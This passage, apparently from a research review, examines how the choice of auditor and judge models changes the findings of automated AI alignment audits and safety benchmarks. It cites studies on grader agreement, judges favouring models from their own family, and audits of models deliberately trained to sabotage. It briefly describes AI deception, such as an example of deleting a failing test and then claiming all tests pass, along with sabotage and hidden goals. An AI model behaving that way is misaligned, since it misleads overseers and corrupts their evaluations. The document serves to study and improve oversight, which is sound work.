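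The researchers also tested the method on a simple program whose selection rule they knew. The program ran six tests on data with no effect, picked the one with the lowest p-value 80% of the time and otherwise picked at random. They calculated that it would produce false positives 22% of the time at a threshold of 0.05, so they could compare the estimated correction with the exact one.

AI analysts often try to correct their p-values for the number of tests they ran. This doesn't solve the problem, because the set of tests they count also depends on what they saw in the data.

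The procedure counts a result as not significant if none of the replays chooses the original analysis. An agent that chooses a different analysis every time would therefore almost never produce a false positive or confirm a real effect, so a low false-positive rate alone does not make the method useful. The correction works best when the request is narrow enough that the agent chooses the same analysis fairly often.

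The correction relies on several other assumptions. The p-value has to be valid for an analyst who planned the test in advance, so the correction can't fix a faulty standard error. The people or groups in the data have to be independent of one another, which rules out most time series. The agent has to describe its analysis accurately and recognise a match. The user can't have changed the request after seeing early results, because the researcher can replay only the agent.

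The hardest assumption to check seems to be that selection works similarly in small and large samples. In a tenth of the data, a typical z-statistic of 3 shrinks to about 3 × √0.1 = 0.95. The agent may therefore miss effects in the subsamples that it would notice in the full data, and the replays would then underestimate how strongly it selects. More replays don't help, since they only measure the agent's behaviour on small samples more precisely.

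Even a perfect correction covers only one agent with one prompt. Suppose one model always measures trading volume in dollars and another always measures it in shares. Each chooses its analysis regardless of the p-value, so a1 equals a0 and the correction changes neither p-value. The first model still reports significant growth and the second a significant decline.

### What each method costs and covers

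| Method | Cost | Variation it covers | Variation it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed multiverse | median of $56 and 3.2 hours of agent time per management paper | listed choices on one dataset | options that the model didn't list or wrongly rejected |
| ForkSCOPE | $804 for 223 finished analyses | choices that differ within the collection | choices that every analyst made the same way |
| m-value | about $100 for the immigration question | analyses by one model with several personas | methods the model doesn't use |
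| Replay | about 240 reruns for each corrected p-value | sampling error and one agent's selection of results | other models and other prompts |

The $804 and $100 costs are not directly comparable. The $804 excludes the cost of producing the analyses, and the $100 apparently excludes the AI review of about 6,000 regressions, since 60 runs at $1.68 each already come to about $100. However, one comparison set can be used for every published result on the same question, while a replay corrects a single p-value. At $1.68 a run, 240 reruns would cost about $400, though the price depends heavily on the model and the task.

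These methods measure between-model variance only if the researcher uses more than one model. The listed multiverse is the easiest to extend, because lists from several models can be combined into one set of specifications, and ForkSCOPE could add choices found in earlier analyses. An m-value could also use a comparison set drawn from several models. Replay can't be extended in this way, so a researcher could correct each model's p-value separately but would still have to explain why the models chose different analyses.

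The right method therefore depends on what the user asked for and how many tests the agent ran. If the user asked for a compelling finding, selection is the main danger, and replay addresses it directly. If the user named the outcome and the agent ran few tests, there is less selection to correct, and a listed multiverse is more useful because it shows which choices the answer depends on.

### How many alternatives to show

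Readers rarely think of alternative analyses themselves. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people what they believed about a question, showed them AI-generated analyses and then asked again. Some participants saw a single analysis with an extreme result, and others saw several analyses with different results.

Participants who saw only the extreme result moved further towards it. Those who also saw alternatives relied on it less and ended closer to the median of all the analyses. When the researchers asked what to try next, participants rarely suggested a specific different choice. Seeing several analyses took more mental effort, and showing nine instead of three added little benefit.

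The result suggests that a report can convey much of the uncertainty with only a few alternative analyses, provided they differ in the choices that change the answer. For trading volume, a reader would learn more from one dollar-based and one share-based estimate than from nine variants of either. Ending closer to the median isn't the same as being right, though, because the median depends on which analyses are in the set.

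## What this means for audits and evaluations done by one model

Developers and outside researchers now use AI models to examine other AI models. In a typical automated audit, an auditor model converses with a target system and tries to bring out behaviour such as deception. A judge model grades the transcripts, and the people running the audit turn the grades into an overall finding, often with a model's help. Each step involves choices like those in a data analysis, so the finding can depend on which models did the work.

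Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, follows this pattern. A researcher supplies a seed instruction describing a scenario to try. The auditor plays the user, simulates the results of any tools the target calls, and can roll a conversation back to try another approach. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to the non-profit Meridian Labs so that people will see its results as neutral, but users still have to choose the models that run it.

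Some audits use the same model as auditor and judge. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles, and *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditors from different developers and three judges, also from different developers. Running 181 seed instructions with each auditor gave 362 transcripts per target, and scoring each transcript with all three judges gave 1,086 scores. According to the documentation for Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the model for each role is a separate setting, so swapping one takes little effort, though the extra runs add cost.

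### Two graders and 1,000 transcripts

Suppose graders A and B read the same 1,000 audit transcripts and flag those that show misconduct. (The figures are invented.)

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A does not flag | 40 | 930 | 970 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

They agree on 950 transcripts, or 95%, but nearly all of those are ones that neither flagged. A grader that never flagged anything would agree with A 97% of the time.

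Cohen's kappa, which Goel and colleagues used to measure similarity between models, corrects for this with the formula (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). If each grader flagged as many transcripts as it did before but chose them at random, the two would agree on 0.03 × 0.06 + 0.97 × 0.94 = 0.9136 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.9136) / (1 − 0.9136), or about 0.42. The grader that never flags anything would get a kappa of 0, the value expected by chance.

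A developer who used model A would report misconduct in 3% of transcripts, and one who used model B would report 6%. The usual 95% intervals, roughly 2 to 4% and 4.5 to 7.5%, don't overlap, because they account only for sampling error.

The overlap between the graders also gives a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. If every flag is correct, A found 20 of B's 60 cases, or a third. If A found a third of all cases, its 30 flags imply about 90 cases in total, about 20 of which neither grader caught. This assumes that the graders miss cases independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, the true number is higher.

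### Choosing what to probe

The AI analysts in the earlier experiments all received the same data, but an auditor produces its own data by holding conversations. Two auditors with the same seed instruction will hold different conversations, and a judge can grade only the conversations that took place.

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) varied which models served as target, auditor and judge. They used eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios and ran each combination ten times with their own tool, SimpleAudit. The targets were Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, each in its normal version and in a version altered to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The auditors and judges were Qwen3.5 models at least as large as the target. In a second analysis, GPT-5 could also fill either role.

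The reported partial η² for each role is the variance that the role explains divided by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance, so the three values need not add up to 1.

| Role | Qwen3.5 models only | GPT-5 added as auditor and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The target mattered most, as it should, but the auditor and judge also had substantial effects. Gautam and colleagues argue that much of the judge's effect disappears when an audit compares two targets, because a strict judge is strict with both, though they did not measure how much. The auditor's effect does not cancel in the same way. Stronger auditors lowered the normal models' scores, and with GPT-5 as auditor, those models scored nearly the same. An auditor that is good at finding failures may therefore be a poor choice for ranking models.

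Every model in this experiment except GPT-5 came from one family, so the results mostly show the effect of using a larger or smaller auditor or judge. Using a model from another developer could have quite a different effect.

Gautam and colleagues also ran Petri 2.0 on the same scenarios. Its score for "concerning" behaviour separated the normal targets from the altered ones almost perfectly with every auditor and judge they considered reliable. But for "admirable" behaviour, the judge explained at least as much variance as the target did (0.26 against 0.20). So how much a result depends on the judge can vary between questions within a single audit, as dependence on the model varied between the six questions about trading.

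Changes to the scenarios can also change a score. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several of the same targets scored lower on taking drastic action without being asked. The likely reason, according to researchers who read the transcripts, is that opportunities for such action came later and were less prominent, and some targets missed or ignored them.

### Grading the same responses again

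Grading the same responses again is a cleaner test of the judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected responses from six models to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded every response under 12 versions of the judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. It graded between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful, depending on the version.

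Most of this variation came from requests about copyright, where the harmful share moved by up to 39.6 percentage points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. People can reasonably disagree about whether paraphrasing a protected text is harmful, so much of the instability probably reflects disagreement about what to measure. Even so, the wording changed whether GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer, though DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model under all 12 versions.

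Zhang then divided the 12 versions among three judges. Average kappa between versions fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Average agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones), fell from 0.89 to 0.74. GLM-5 graded 14.2% of responses harmful and Sonnet 7.9%, but this gap doesn't establish that GLM-5 is stricter, because the two judges had different instructions, as Zhang acknowledges. The first experiment includes Sonnet's results with the instructions that the other judges received.

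| Instructions | Judge in the second experiment | Graded harmful | Graded harmful by Sonnet with the same instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| third wording of each type | GLM-5 | 14.2% | about 17% |
| first two wordings that ask for one overall assessment | MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | about 12% |

With matched instructions, Sonnet was the strictest of the three judges. Anyone who changes the judge and its prompt at the same time can easily attribute a change in the results to the wrong one.

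*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI judges, with about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. On MT-Bench, which contains 2,391 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers, the judges matched human experts 79 to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for agreement expected by chance, were only 0.38 to 0.51.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. If the three possible verdicts (first answer better, second better, tie) were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The percentages leave out comparisons that the human experts called ties, while the kappas apparently include them. The kappas may therefore be low partly because judges handle ties differently from people.

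A judge's rank also depended heavily on the test. JudgeBench asks which of two answers is objectively correct.

| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench (rank of 21) | Kappa on JudgeBench (rank of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1) | 0.84 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2) | 0.88 (1) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 (3) | 0.55 (13) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (5) |

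The judges' scores on MT-Bench were so close that their ranks mean little. Their scores on JudgeBench varied much more, and a team that picked Llama because it ranked fifth on MT-Bench would have had one of the worst judges of correctness.

A model can judge consistently and still be wrong. In the study, Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when it repeated the task, with a reliability of 0.992. Yet it chose the answer in one of the two positions on the page about 69% of the time, although every answer appeared in both positions. Swapping the order of the answers reveals this bias, which repeating the same judgments would not.

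Judges can also be stable because they overlook what matters. The seven judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) scored 0.945 for ignoring changes of style but 0.319 for responding to changes of meaning. They often failed to notice when a claim became more definite, which is a serious weakness in a judge of honesty.

Choosing a newer judge is not a reliable solution. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, regraded four datasets with models of different sizes and releases. No judge was best on all four, and successive releases of MiniMax did not differ reliably in accuracy. The software used to run the judges could also affect the results. When two judges debated, it recorded an unreadable first answer as a vote for option A and did not count how often this happened. Debate appeared to raise accuracy by up to 32 percentage points, but nobody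 can tell how much of that gain came from the debate.

### Preference for the judge's own family

A model acting as judge may favour models from its own developer. To measure this bias, researchers have to separate it from a tendency to score all models highly and from real differences in quality.

*GAUGE* (2026) compared scores from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for the same AI agents. The Claude judge scored all the agents higher than the GPT judge did, but the difference was 0.75 points larger on a seven-point scale for Claude agents than for the others. This comparison can't show which judge was biased, because the GPT judge could have been too harsh on Claude agents or too generous to some of the others.

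*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, gets closer to an answer by comparing each judge's preferences with human labels and with those of six judges from outside its own model family. Most judges favoured related models by this standard too.

The choice of judge has affected rankings more in some tests than in others. In *GAUGE*, the two judges ranked the agents almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.92), about as consistently as a single judge did when it scored a smaller set of transcripts three times. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found that judges were modestly lenient towards models from their own family, but correcting for this left the order much the same. In *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models anticipate what users need, GPT-5.5 came first when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B came first when either Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6 graded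 the same responses. The regrading covered only 50 dialogues, so small differences between the top models could have contributed to the change.

A judge's preference for models from its own family is most likely to matter when the leading models have close scores and one of them is related to the judge. Unlike general strictness, this preference does not cancel out when an audit compares two developers' models.

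### From long logs to an overall finding

Some evaluations produce records far too long for people to read in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for such records and demonstrates it on a run in which an AI agent tried to write a machine-learning paper. The agent launched 79 sub-agents, and together they produced almost 13 million tokens. The tool lines up recorded events, such as messages from the human operator, with labels that judge models assign to each phase of the work. A reader can trace every label to the part of the transcript it came from.

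The analyst has to choose the judge, the categories and the unit to label, such as a single tool call or a chain of actions. Pilditch and colleagues compare these choices to the garden of forking paths. In their demonstration, they found little sign of a sustained hypothesis-forming stage, but that conclusion depends on what counts as forming a hypothesis and on whether the judge recognises it when it is mixed with other work. Transect can use one judge once, one judge repeatedly or several different judges, and it records each answer. Pilditch and colleagues stress that agreement between judges doesn't make a label correct.

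Even when nobody disputes the grades, reaching an overall finding requires choices about how to weigh different behaviours against each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Opus 5 on the automated audit. It cooperated with misuse more readily than Opus 5 but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. A reader worried mainly about misuse might weigh these behaviours differently. Anthropic's assessment also drew on monitoring of internal use and on external tests.

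Gautam and colleagues compared two models for Norwegian public services and found that the largest Borealis model scored higher than the Gemma 3 model of the same size (43.7 against 37.6 out of 100) and had fewer critical failures (15.3% against 22.8%). In the language scenarios, however, Borealis had more critical failures despite a slightly higher average score. Which model is safer for that work depends on whether an agency cares more about the average or the worst cases.

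Qualitative findings can also depend on choices the auditor makes. Suppose the model being audited deletes a failing test and then tells the user that all tests pass. An auditor could call this deception, carelessness or a literal reading of the instructions. Which label fits depends on whether deception requires intent, whether a misleading omission counts, and what the user had allowed.

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends multiverse analysis to open questions. A model breaks a question into decisions, lists the options for each and derives the answer that each set of choices leads to. Other steps check that the options are distinct and that none are missing, then fix any faults. The user can change a decision and see how the answer changes.

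Fifteen people in three fields tested the system. Those working on AI alignment wrote a specification of how an assistant should respond to a controversial or risky request. They wrote it twice, first after comparing four sample answers and then after working through the decisions. Participants said the system helped them see what an answer assumed. Everyone used the ordinary method first, so practice may explain some of the benefit. A model also still proposed the decisions. The lesson for an audit is to state the decisions behind a word like "deceptive" and say which would change the verdict.

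### What carries over from data analysis

The main lesson from data analysis for audits is that repeated runs can agree because of a model's habits. The Codex analysts who nearly all counted shares and the judge that kept favouring one position were both consistent for reasons unrelated to the truth. The specific numbers don't carry over to audits. Audits often look for rare behaviour, so a few extra flags can double the reported rate. The auditor also influences the evidence, which doesn't happen when every analyst receives the same file. The swap experiments compare scores and grades, so they don't show how often two complete audits would reach opposite written conclusions.

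Audits of models with planted flaws can show which auditor is right. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless models. A human auditor, working with an automated one, examined all five without knowing which were harmless. Because Anthropic knew the answer, a wrong verdict counted as an error and not just a difference of opinion. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes similar tests, in which AI agents uncovered hidden goals.

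Passing such a test is limited evidence that an auditor is reliable. An auditor who classified all five models correctly could still have a long-run accuracy of only 55% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval). The saboteurs had also not learned to hide their sabotage, so subtler problems could be much harder to find.

Planted differences can also show what a score measures. In Gautam and colleagues' runs of Petri, the score for unprompted bizarre behaviour depended far more on the target than on the auditor or judge. But for two of the three model sizes, it was no better than chance at distinguishing normal models from those that no longer refused harmful requests. The score may still be a good measure of bizarre behaviour, but a team that chose it because it was stable across auditors and judges would have learned little about refusals.

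An open-ended audit of a new model has no known correct answers to check the findings against. If one auditor finds deception and another doesn't, the first may have misread a transcript, the second may have asked the wrong questions, or they may define deception differently. People can settle some of these disagreements by reading the transcripts, but the transcripts don't show how the model would behave in situations the auditor didn't test.

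### One model or several

Using the same judge model lets a developer compare this year's scores with last year's, because the judge's general strictness affects both equally. Gautam and colleagues say that changing the judge, auditor, scenarios or settings creates a new measuring instrument. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes change hosted models without announcing it, so the judge may change even if the developer doesn't replace it. When a developer has to replace a judge, it can grade a set of old transcripts with both judges to see how much of any change in scores comes from the replacement.

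A panel of cheaper models can cost less than one expensive model, which weakens the cost argument for using a single judge. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that grading an agent transcript costs $0.04 with Gemini 3 Flash and $0.42 with Claude Opus 4.8. It estimated $0.89 per transcript for a panel of top models from three providers and $0.34 for a panel of cheaper models from the same providers.

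Adding a second auditor takes many more tokens than adding a second judge, because it requires new conversations. In SimpleAudit, the target used about 48% of the tokens, the auditor 34% and the judge 18%. A second judge of similar size would therefore increase token use by about a fifth, while a second auditor would roughly double it. The auditor's effect is also less likely than the judge's to cancel out. With a limited budget, a team could grade every conversation with two judges and rerun a random sample of scenarios with a second auditor.

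More judges help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues took the majority of five repeated votes from one small judge, which raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Using models from different providers is a better choice, but the earlier evidence showed that even these share many errors. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges from different providers ranked three ways of producing legal reasoning in the same order. They agreed with one another far more than the human experts did, but their common pattern did not match the human scores well. Auditors can find one model's peculiarities by adding a model from a second provider, but they need human checks or planted answers to find a mistake that all the models make.

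### What a report should disclose

Several of these studies propose reporting standards. The table combines their main points with what the swap experiments suggest.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Models | exact version and settings of the target, auditor and judge |
| Instructions | full prompts, scenarios and grading rules, with results for at least one rewording |
| Harness | tools, limits on the length of a conversation, and what happens to failed runs or unreadable grades |
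| Runs | number of scenarios and repetitions, and the spread between them |
| Second provider | separate results for each auditor and judge, including any changes in ranking |
| Known answers | detection rate and false alarms on planted flaws |
| Human check | how readers chose the transcripts, and kappa as well as percentage agreement |
| Overall finding | how the report weighs different behaviours, and what the audit did not test |

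The number of runs can mislead if the number of scenarios isn't also given. *Alignment Forecasting* used 1,500 audits for each method it compared, but they covered 15 kinds of failure, with 100 seed instructions each. Scores for the same kind of failure were similar, so the researchers did not treat the 1,500 results as independent. Repeating runs within a scenario still matters because scores vary from run to run. In SimpleAudit, a single run of a normal model typically scored 8.3 points away from the ten-run average on a 100-point scale.

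Results from a second provider are most useful when the report shows them separately. In the invented example, the average of 4.5% does not show that one grader reported twice as much misconduct as the other. Separate results also let readers check whether each grader favours models from its own family.

A human check should include transcripts that no grader flagged, because checking only the flagged ones would correct false alarms but not find cases that both graders missed. For the 1,000 transcripts, a person could read the 70 that at least one grader flagged and a random 200 of the other 930. If the graders had missed 20 cases, the random sample would contain about four of them on average. If the person found none in the sample, the 95% upper limit on missed cases would be about 1.5% of the unflagged transcripts, or 14 cases.
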